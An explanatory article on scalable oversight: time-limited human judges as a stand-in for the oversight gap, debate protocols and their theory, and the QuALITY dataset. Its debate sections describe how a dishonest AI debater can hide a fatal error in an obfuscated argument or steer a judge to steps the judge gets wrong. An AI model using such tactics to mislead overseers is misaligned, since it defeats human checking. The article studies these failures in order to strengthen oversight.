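# Time limits on human judges as a stand-in for the gap between overseers and more capable AI systems

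## Why experimenters hurry their judges

AI safety researchers sometimes put people under a time limit to learn whether humans can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. A typical experiment gives one person, the judge, a question about a long text and a fixed number of seconds or minutes to decide which answer is right. The judge may get help from an AI system or from other people playing the part of one. The experimenter then compares the judge's verdict with the untimed label, the answer people agreed on after reading the whole text at their own pace. The time limit stands in for the oversight gap, which is the difference between what a judge can establish alone and the abilities or information the supervised system has.

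Experimenters put time limits on judges because the case they care about, people overseeing a more capable AI system, is hard to score. Suppose a company has a system that gives better medical advice than any doctor, and a procedure that should help ordinary people notice when the advice is bad. To test the procedure, someone has to mark those people's verdicts right or wrong. No doctor can do that with confidence if the system is better than every doctor, so the only way left to check the verdicts is to act on the advice and see which patients get better.

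Some tasks can be scored without human judgement. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but that hardly matters for scoring because the rules of Go determine who has won. Cotra is concerned with what she calls fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice or summarising a document, where no rule determines how good the result is and people have to judge it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, add the practical obstacle that no system at the time broadly exceeded human abilities, so techniques for supervising such systems were often unnecessary and cumbersome on the models they had.

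### Scalable oversight and its protocols

This field is usually called scalable oversight, a term that goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). Its meaning has since changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. The 2016 definition concerns how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) define the field as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills" that matter for the task. Some recent work covers both, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which describes supervision that is "scarce, limited, or less capable than the systems being supervised".

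Limiting judges' time reproduces the problem of oversight directly if the problem is that people have too little time for it. If the problem is that the system outperforms its overseers, the time limit is only an analogy, which needs to be defended.

The common method of training AI systems on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) had a person compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour and say which was better, and the agent learned to behave in ways that fitted those preferences. With language models, people score or rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable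 Experts* that if the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

Researchers have therefore looked for oversight protocols, which are set procedures for helping a judge reach a verdict. The best known is debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without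 having thought of passports beforehand. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. Most later experimenters have simplified the game by assigning the debaters opposite answers.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge may question the adviser before deciding. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a non-expert deals with an expert who may be lying and no opponent is there to object. This is a severe test of the judge, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) warn in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably easy for debate to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer so often.

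RLHF is in everyday use, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known case of a leading AI laboratory using debate or related protocols in production. The evidence about these protocols comes from theory and from experiments, which need questions with known answers.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Cotra wrote about the language model GPT-3, which seemed to have learned enough about illness to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, yet tended to imitate a random internet user when asked for help. She wanted to know how people who understood less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had got it.

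She proposed sandwiching, which places the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In her examples, people who cannot code would try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. People who know very little economics or physics would do the same for a model that answers long questions in the subject. And people fluent in only one of two languages would try to match bilingual people in training a translation model.

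Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental design. The non-experts may use any technique, including long conversations with the untrustworthy model, but they may not get help from the experts or use material that experts have already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied with the result, the experts assess it. The ban is strict because the aim is to find a technique that people could trust on the first attempt with no expert to correct them, as they would have to with a system that outperforms the experts too.

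For their own trial, Bowman and colleagues then relaxed the design by dropping the live experts and scoring the non-experts against the known answers of existing multiple-choice tests. This let them consider any task with trustworthy labels, but it made the trial somewhat less realistic, since few questions worth asking an advanced AI system come with four options and one unambiguous answer. Kenton and colleagues made the same change and also replaced the human non-experts with weaker language models, which cost less and allow faster experiments.

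### Withholding time

In all three of Cotra's examples, the less capable people lack knowledge or a skill rather than time. The right degree of ignorance is awkward to arrange, because the model has to be better than the non-experts and worse than the experts on the same task. Bowman and colleagues remarked that in 2022 nobody could assume suitable tasks and models existed. By limiting competent people's time, an experimenter can create a gap without finding experts or a specialist subject, and can in principle widen or narrow it by changing the time limit.

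The experimenter chooses a task that ordinary people do well when they have time, such as answering questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and then limits their time. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for stories that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so their participants had to rely on an AI assistant to find the relevant passages. The experimenter then scores the hurried judges against the answers of people who had read the whole story. Experimenters hope that the gap between hurried and unhurried readers roughly resembles the gap between the best human expert and a system more capable than any expert.

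The argument depends on unhurried people agreeing with one another, and on some important tasks they would not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this, and they can still disagree about some of the parts when the task is broken into smaller ones. More time would not necessarily yield a label in such cases. The limit also has to stop judges before they would have stopped by themselves, because a limit that nobody reaches takes very little away from them.

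In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) explain why they limited their judges' time. They name two situations in which people cannot readily check an answer: dense technical writing that calls for expert knowledge, and long texts that contain the answer but would take a great deal of time to search. They took long texts as their case study and gave judges 90 seconds with the passage so that nobody could read it through. They concede that the limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked.

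Experimenters have two other usual ways of making an oversight gap, and sometimes combine them:

- A time limit withholds the minutes that a judge would need to work through material that is otherwise open to inspection.
- A hidden-text design withholds the material itself, as in the debates of Michael and colleagues, where the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story.
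- A less expert or weaker judge lacks the knowledge or skill to make full use of the material, however long it stays on the screen.

The last of these is closest to Cotra's original examples, and researchers still use it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who wants software but cannot fully specify it or reliably check what the model proposes. The paper attributes the user's difficulty to limited "cognitive bandwidth" or insufficient expertise in software development, so even here lack of expertise is not the only handicap.

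### Three claims that a time limit might support

Experimenters can use a time limit to support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that a task is hard to do quickly. They establish this by comparing hurried and unhurried readers on the same questions, which doesn't require an AI system.

A stronger claim is that a protocol helps hurried people. Testing it requires comparing hurried judges who have the protocol with equally hurried judges who do not. Parrish and colleagues made such a comparison with written arguments for two competing answers, and found that the arguments did not improve the judges' accuracy. A time limit suits this kind of test well because both groups work under the same handicap and the untimed labels show who was right.

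The disputed claim is that the protocol would also help people oversee systems more capable than they are. This assumes that people who are short of time make the same kinds of mistakes as people who lack the necessary knowledge or ability, which comparisons among hurried people cannot test. One reason to doubt the assumption is that a hurried judge who accepts a misleading quotation from a story could have caught the trick by reading two more pages, while a judge who has never studied the relevant mathematics may reread a false proof all week without finding the error. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It classes mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable, but treats as fundamental the problem that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and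 extended time.

Kenton and colleagues raise a related objection to hidden-text designs. They expect the gap between people and superhuman systems to extend, in the long run, to mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they would like experiments to create gaps of that kind. They do not make this objection to time limits, but it applies equally there, because a judge with 90 seconds has the same abilities as a judge with an hour.

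A time limit reproduces a real overseer's situation fairly to the extent that the overseer would also be short of time. Among the reasons people give wrong answers, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, separate lack of domain knowledge from limited cognitive capacity. Under limited capacity they include questions that take too much computation for a person to evaluate, "especially in a short period of time". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise acknowledges that evaluators could sometimes find what they need through extensive research, and fail to only because so much effort is not feasible in practice. The dispute is over how much of the gap is quantitative, meaning a judge could close it alone with enough time, and how much is qualitative, meaning no amount of the judge's own time would close it.

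## Judges with bounded time in the theory of debate

In the theory of debate, the judge is limited in time rather than ability. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they modeled the judge as a computer program whose only restriction was that it finish within a bounded number of steps. This let them prove which questions the program would answer correctly by watching two far more powerful debaters. If a limit on computation is a fair model of a human overseer, these proofs give experimenters a reason to limit their judges' time. But a limit on computation differs in several ways from a time limit on a person, and the proofs depend on conditions that a hurried person may not meet.

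### The polynomial-time judge

The limit is on how fast the judge's running time grows as the question gets longer. Write n for the length of the question, including any text that comes with it. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, apart from a constant factor. A program that takes n² steps needs four times as long when n doubles, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs twice as long for every symbol added and soon becomes too slow to use. Computer scientists therefore use polynomial time as a rough definition of what can be computed in practice.

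They sort yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them:

- P contains the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer alone.
- NP contains the questions where a "yes" has a proof that such a program can check once someone supplies it. One example is whether a large number has a factor greater than 1 but below a limit stated in the question. When the limit is large too, finding the factor may be hard, but anyone can check it by dividing.
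- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can count the primes among 2ⁿ numbers this way, because it goes through them one at a time and keeps only the running total.

PSPACE includes all of P and NP. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger than either, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of training an AI system. A judge who answers questions directly, for the system to copy, can give correct answers only to questions in P. A judge who checks a single agent's proposals can handle questions in NP. If a second agent may object, the judge can also decide whether some proposal survives every objection, and each further round adds another layer of reply. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle every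 question in PSPACE.

Their theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many moves, gives the right answer. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any question in PSPACE. By a standard theorem of complexity theory, one can rewrite it in this form: is there a first move for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, there is a second move for Alice, and so on, until a polynomial-time check accepts the whole sequence of moves?
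2. Let Alice and Bob play this as a game. Alice wants the check to accept and Bob wants it to reject.
3. If the true answer is yes, Alice always has a move that keeps her winning, because that is what the rewritten question means. If the true answer is no, Bob always has one.
4. The judge reads the finished sequence, which is only polynomially long, and runs the check on it once.
5. If both debaters have played perfectly, the check accepts when the true answer is yes and rejects when it is no.

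A debate of 20 alternating moves, with two options at each, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible endings. If the judge needs a minute to see who has won at any one ending, checking all of them would take about two years of nonstop work. A single adviser could reduce this to about 17 hours. To prove that Alice can always win, the adviser would have to show her answer to every series of replies Bob might make, and Bob's ten choices leave 1,024 endings to check. In a debate, Bob picks the replies that he thinks will hurt Alice most, and the judge needs only one minute to check the ending they reach. Two more moves would quadruple the number of endings, but the judge would still check only one.

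The judge learns something from that minute only if the debaters are good. The judge can see at the end that Alice won, but not that Bob missed a better move halfway through. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play a single game of Go and concludes that the winner is probably the better player. A single line of play is good evidence about the others only when strong opponents chose it.

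Long calculations can become debates too. Counting primes is one example, shown here with small numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, and 15 of them are no greater than 50. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must state how many lie in each half of the range, and since her two figures have to add up to 26, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and Bob points again. After about seven splits, Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check her addition and test that one number, finding that 91 is 7 times 13.

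Bob could choose the right half each time because he knew the true counts. In practice, he could not know them for very large ranges, since even the best known method of counting primes takes exponentially long. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which avoids this problem. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

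### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debaters with limited computing power face a problem that the theorem does not cover. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several faults in the rules, according to the summary in BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, *Debate Update*. But they found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

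*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with an example from cryptography. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two random primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that at least one assertion is false, but he can't tell which. He has to choose an interval anyway, and Alice divides it again. This repeats until one candidate is left. The judge divides the large number by it, finds a remainder, and declares Alice the winner.

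The judge in that debate checked the final step correctly, and it was as Alice described it, but the error was somewhere else. If one assertion in ten is false at every level and Bob can only guess, he will follow the false ones through six levels in one debate out of a million. Another hour would not help the judge, because factoring the number would take far longer.

When a hurried judge reaches the wrong verdict, the cause may therefore be a failure by the honest debater. The 2018 theorem assumes that such failures don't happen, and two later protocols are attempts to address them.

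### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) limits the honest debater's computation as well as the judge's, but leaves the dishonest debater's unlimited.

They start with a procedure that would answer the question if someone carried it out in full. It takes T steps, and at some of those steps it calls for a human judgement. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One of the instructions is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and a person has to decide what counts as a clear flaw. The debate then goes like this:

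1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step.
2. Bob goes through her transcript and points to one step he says is wrong, together with the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that one step. If the step calls for a human judgement, the judge asks a person.

The theorem gives a debate protocol that always reaches the right answer for any yes-or-no problem that such a procedure decides in T steps, using questions to the human of length l. The honest debater needs time O(T log T), the judge needs time O(l log T), and the human answers O(1) questions. Here O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of", so O(1) does not grow with T. The honest debater does little more work than carrying out the procedure once. If a language model drafted a legal contract, a person would have to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences, however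 long the contract was.

This version requires cross-examination, an idea from earlier OpenAI work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (*Writeup*). It lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript, and lets the judge and debaters question independent copies of a debater, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent. Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice and Bob narrow the dispute by halving the calculation, as in the prime-counting example. The human still answers a constant number of questions, but the judge's time depends on how much memory the calculation uses.

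The theorem also assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question and that the debaters can predict it. A second theorem relaxes the first assumption by treating each human answer as a random draw, as if the judge had asked a randomly chosen person. It requires the procedure to be robust, meaning that if the probability of each human answer shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K times that amount, where the number K sets the degree of robustness. Averaging many answers is robust in this sense, but checking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even is not, because one changed answer reverses the result.

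Under this condition, the honest debater needs time O(K²T log T) and the judge needs O(K²) human judgements. The debater with the right answer wins with probability at least three fifths, and repeating the debate can raise this probability. In the caffeine example, Alice might claim that three quarters of people would see a flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people whether they see a flaw, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to three quarters. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and it saves the most if K is constant.

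Both theorems need little human judgement only because they make a strong assumption, that a person with enough time to read the whole transcript could tell whether it is correct. This assumes that the oversight gap is quantitative, and experimenters assume the same when they use untimed labels. Of all the results about debate, these theorems fit the time-limited experiments best, because in both settings someone could have checked everything but the judge checks only a part.

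The same condition keeps obfuscated arguments out. To argue that a large number is prime by ruling out every factor, Alice would have to write down every division, and there are far too many. She can't hide an error in a part of the argument that she never wrote down. But honest debaters can't use short arguments either. In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a system defending a piece of software would have to document how and why every part of it worked, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

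### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in that paper keeps the debate short and gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. In each round the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probabilities he gives for its parts. In the last round it compares his probability with a human judgement. If Alice named the direction of Bob's error correctly, she gains in proportion to the error. Otherwise she loses.

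In the example of the number that Alice calls prime, suppose for simplicity that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob no longer has to find the false one. He can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true while stating that one of the ten must be false, so he remains confident that her main claim is wrong. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error falls to about one point. She gains very little because she cannot find a subclaim on which Bob is badly wrong.

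The theorem limits what Alice can gain by lying. For any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that holds her average gain to at most p/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small margin, where p is the fraction of questions she answers correctly, ρ measures how fragile the argument is, and d is the number of levels in the debate. Bob's strategy needs somewhat more computation than hers. The extra computation rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small.

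An honest Alice can gain at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim correctly herself and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the claim that most studies support a certain drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be overturned to eliminate the majority, so ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies. A mathematical proof that needs all q of its steps is much more fragile. A single error in a randomly chosen step always ruins the proof, even though each step has only a 1/q chance of being wrong, so ρ = q.

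In training, the number of debates before Alice is visibly penalized for lying grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is on the order of 64 debates. If Bob instead had to guess among ten subclaims at each level, he would find the flaw about once in 1,000 debates.

When every argument Alice can find is unstable, she may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so any single verdict may be wrong. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy from the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to produce such a Bob in some other way. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability.

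### How much the judge has to read

Neither protocol specifies exactly how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this in bits, the zeros and ones in which a computer stores text. The judge may read any bit of the question or the debate and use it to decide which bit to read next. The paper defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays well. The debate itself can be any length.

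Writing the calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, gives an upper limit on how many bits the judge needs to read. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the address of one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the address, the output and the two inputs. With s gates, an address takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in all, or 23 bits for a circuit of 1,048,576 gates.

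The same trick works on the judge. In the 2018 theorem, the judge checks the finished debate with a polynomial-time calculation, which Alice can also write out for Bob to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this step to show that O(log n) look-ups are enough for every problem in PSPACE. They also prove that the problems a judge can decide with O(log n) look-ups are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a class that allows the program some extra information depending only on the length of the question.

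If the answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question, the judge needs at least log₂ n look-ups. A judge who makes k look-ups can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different bits, counting every path the search might take. With fewer than log₂ n look-ups, there is therefore some bit the judge would never look at, and changing it could reverse the true answer without affecting the verdict. Letting the judge make random choices saves at most about three look-ups, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

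For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of look-ups the judge needs at around 20, however complex the problem. This is the lower limit, log₂ of a million. The upper limit is still small compared with a million, but it depends on the size of the judge's check. By their formula, a check with n² gates, where n is the question's length in bits, would take up to 43 look-ups, and one with n³ gates up to 63.

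However, the debaters in this theory again have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob can always find the faulty gate. The paper lists as open problems whether so few look-ups would be enough for debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already tested a judge with a limited view, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the six pixels were chosen at random from the digit, the classifier identified it correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. They then had two programs each name a digit, one of them correctly, and take turns revealing pixels to support their claims. The programs could choose pixels misleadingly but could not change them. The honest program won for 88.9 per cent of the images, or 74.4 per cent when the dishonest program did not have to commit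 to a digit in advance.

### A growth rate is not a stopwatch

A polynomial bound describes how the judge's time grows as questions get longer, while a 45-second limit is constant. If a judge takes n² steps, doubling the length of the text quadruples the time needed, but the limit stays at 45 seconds. The bound also can't be converted into seconds for a particular story, because the definition ignores constant factors. A judge who took 45 seconds over a 5,000-word story and a judge who took a year could both be working in polynomial time. To test a claim about growth, an experimenter would need to measure how much time judges need for texts of several different lengths, which isn't possible with one set of stories and one time limit.

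The polynomial-time judge in the 2018 theorem could also read the whole text several times before the debate began, because reading n symbols takes about n steps. A person who needs 15 to 30 minutes to read a story, however, can read only 2.5 to 5 per cent of it in 45 seconds.

A judge who looks up a few places is therefore the closer model of a hurried reader. If finding and reading a sentence takes five seconds, the judge can read nine sentences in 45 seconds, and the experiment tests whether the debaters can direct the judge to the right nine. The same limit might work for much longer texts, since a text a thousand times longer adds only about ten look-ups to the theoretical minimum. In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate of this kind about a large change to a computer program. The debaters narrow their dispute until it depends on which version of a software library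 is in use, which a person can check quickly without reading the change.

The resemblance is only partial. A program goes straight to an address, whereas a person has to search the page unless a debater has quoted or marked the passage. A person can also skim a story for its gist, which has no counterpart in a model based on counting bits. Sentences often mean little out of context, too. Irving and colleagues consider a judge who can take in only three statements at a time from a debate of 100. In theory, this judge is as powerful as one who follows the whole debate, but they suspect that people would judge less well this way.

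The bigger difference is in how well the judge performs each small step. In the theory, a tighter limit reduces the number of steps the judge takes without affecting how well the judge takes them. Hurried people, however, may reason worse about what they do read. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. They cite two studies in which time pressure affected this bias and one in which it did not. If time pressure does affect it, a time limit changes both how much judges read and how well they reason, and an experimenter who sees only the final verdicts can't tell whether the judges read too little or reasoned badly.

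Even a low rate of error on small steps can make a judge's verdicts unreliable. Suppose a judge gets one step in a hundred wrong. If the disputed step were chosen at random, the verdict would be right 99 per cent of the time. But a transcript of a million steps would contain 10,000 steps the judge gets wrong, and a dishonest debater who knows the judge well can steer the dispute to one of them.

Asking several people helps when their errors are independent, but it does not correct a mistake that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) leave open whether their results extend to a judge who gives wrong answers on some set of questions. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of reliability in the judge, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but they do not know whether people are above that threshold.

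Irving and colleagues are also uncertain whether every argument breaks down into steps that a person can check. In one of their examples, a judge has to decide whether a conclusion follows from three statements about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, that both debaters accept. The judge knows some basic mathematics but no category theory, yet can follow the logic without knowing what the terms mean. If all expert reasoning were like this, lacking expertise would amount to lacking time, and a time limit would be a good stand-in for both. Irving and colleagues doubt that all expert reasoning is like this, because people often reason with concepts that nobody knows how to formalise. They hoped to learn more from debates between people, including in fields "where experts have much more time than the judge".

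## A reading test built from hurried and unhurried readers

Many of the experiments that limit judges' time take their texts and questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built at New York University. The test suits these experiments because people had already answered every question in two ways, some after reading the whole text and others after seeing it for less than a minute. The researchers originally wanted to measure how well language models understand long documents, and they hurried some readers only to find out which questions were too easy.

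Most language models at the time could process only a few hundred words at once, and most reading tests used passages of about that length. For NarrativeQA, the best-known test with longer texts, people wrote questions from summaries of books and film scripts, and more than 60 per cent of these are "what" or "who" questions. Pang and colleagues wanted questions that a model could not answer by picking out a few matching sentences.

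Researchers often get difficult questions by paying writers to fool a model. That would not have worked for QuALITY, because models did so badly on long texts that the writers would have learned very little from their failures. Pang and colleagues used hurried people instead. They expected a shallow model to do roughly what a person can do in 40 seconds, which is skim or search for a keyword. If most hurried people found the answer, the question did not require much understanding of the text. Oversight researchers later used hurried readers to stand in for people dealing with a strong model, rather than for a weak model as in QuALITY.

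### Writers, hurried readers and unhurried readers

QuALITY has 381 texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Of these, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of them are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Another 66 are articles from the magazine *Slate*, and the remaining 30 are other nonfiction.

Pang and colleagues hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. For each text, two writers each wrote ten questions with four answer options, for a total of 7,620 questions. They earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that met three conditions: most unhurried readers agreed with the writer's answer, most unhurried readers found the question answerable and unambiguous, and most hurried readers got it wrong. Writers earned the bonus on an average of 4.2 questions in ten.

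Five hurried readers then answered each question. Pang and colleagues call this step speed validation, and it works as follows:

1. The reader studies the question and the four options without a time limit, but cannot see the text.
2. The reader presses a button, which reveals the text and starts a 45-second countdown. The reader may skim or use the browser's search function.
3. After 40 seconds the text disappears, and the reader has 5 more seconds to choose an answer. A blank counts as wrong.

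The hurried readers got $2.25 for a set of ten questions, plus $0.20 for each correct answer. One question in each set checked their effort, and the researchers wrote it to be answerable in 45 seconds. It might ask who spoke a certain line, which a single search would show. Readers got 83.8 per cent of these questions right. They were clearly trying, but they still missed about one in six that they were meant to have time to answer.

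The unhurried readers read a whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. For each question they also said whether it had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader would need, and which wrong option was most tempting. Three people did this for the questions meant for training models, and five for those meant for testing them. They earned $6.50 per text, plus $0.50 for each question where both their answer and their opinion of whether it was answerable matched the majority.

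The hurried and unhurried readers came from the same pool of 45 people, who had passed an entrance test that 148 took. Because the hurried readers were not a less able group, the difference in results comes mainly from the time they had. For the same reason, QuALITY cannot show how less able people would have done.

Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of the 7,620 questions and dropped those that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. They labelled a question HARD if most hurried readers got it wrong and EASY otherwise, which made 3,360 questions, or 49.9 per cent, HARD. To estimate how well people do without a time limit, they had three new readers answer each of 367 questions about 20 randomly chosen texts. The readers' majority answer matched the answer marked correct on 93.5 per cent of all these questions, 89.1 per cent of the HARD ones and 97.0 per cent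 of the EASY ones.

The hurried readers got 48.2 per cent of the writers' questions right, a figure that appears only in an appendix. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Comparing their score with the 93.5 per cent would be misleading, because that is the score of three people voting. The individual unhurried readers agreed with the label 91.2 per cent of the time, though their own votes had helped to decide it. By that measure, the time limit lowered a reader's accuracy by about 43 percentage points.

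The time limit reduced accuracy less as readers gained practice. Hurried readers averaged 39.5 per cent in the first round and 58.4 per cent in the last, probably because they had found better ways to search. Over the same rounds, the writers were getting feedback on how to make their questions harder. An experimenter who recruits beginners for a single session would therefore probably find a wider gap than one who uses experienced judges, even with the same time limit.

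Some of the hurried readers' correct answers may also have been guesses made without using the text. Pang and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTaV3-large on QuALITY and a much larger set of school reading tests, then gave it only the questions and options. It got 43.3 per cent of the test questions right, about five points below the hurried readers. They did not test people this way, so it is unclear how much the 40 seconds with the text added to what a person could have guessed from the options.

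### What HARD selects

Pang and colleagues hoped that the questions hurried readers missed would require understanding the whole text. The unhurried readers' ratings only weakly support this. In 26.1 per cent of the ratings for HARD questions, they judged that a reader needed a third of the text or more, compared with 21.7 per cent for EASY questions. The most common rating for both was a long paragraph or two. In nearly a fifth of the ratings for HARD questions, they judged that a sentence or two was enough.

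These ratings are too noisy to rule out a larger difference. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The median alpha for ratings of how much text was needed was 0.12.

If the ratings are roughly right, though, many HARD questions are hard for hurried readers mainly because finding the right paragraph takes time. In an oversight experiment, a debater or an AI assistant can quote that paragraph, so the judge has only a few places to check, as in the theory of debate.

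Pang and colleagues tested whether models could answer from short excerpts. They gave a model only about 300 words from each text, selected by using the correct answer as a search query. The best score on the development questions, a set for testing models while they are being built, was 78.3 per cent overall and 77.7 per cent on HARD. When the search used the question instead, the best score was 53.6 per cent. Pang and colleagues took the 15-point gap between the 78.3 per cent score and human performance as evidence that excerpts are not enough. But the models were weak by later standards, so some of the gap may come from poor reading rather than missing text. The score may also overstate how well excerpts work, since a search that uses the correct answer can reveal which option is correct. Pang and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with ordinary ones.

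A hurried reader can also miss a question because a wrong option looks right. One HARD question asks how a woman named Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The correct option is that she regrets reacting before watching all of it. Two wrong options are that she is upset because it glorifies the military and that she is frustrated because it tokenizes a Mexican family. Someone who searched for "Chevrolet" and landed on her first reaction could easily choose one of these.

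The bonus gave writers a reason to include tempting wrong options, and after each round Pang and colleagues told them which ones had worked best. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the text gives a score of only 26.6 per cent, so the correct answer rarely stands out by its wording. Tempting wrong options are useful in a test of debate because the dishonest debater needs something plausible to defend. But they probably also make hurried people look less reliable than they would be on questions not designed to mislead. Every writer worked for the same bonus, so QuALITY has no such questions for comparison.

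Chance also affects which questions are HARD, because five readers are too few to classify a question reliably. If 60 per cent of all hurried readers would get a question right, there is still a 32 per cent chance that at least three of the five will miss it and make it HARD. A question that only 40 per cent would get right has the same chance of being EASY. A new group of hurried readers would therefore probably do better on the HARD questions than the original readers did, which makes the original scores a poor baseline for judges helped by a protocol.

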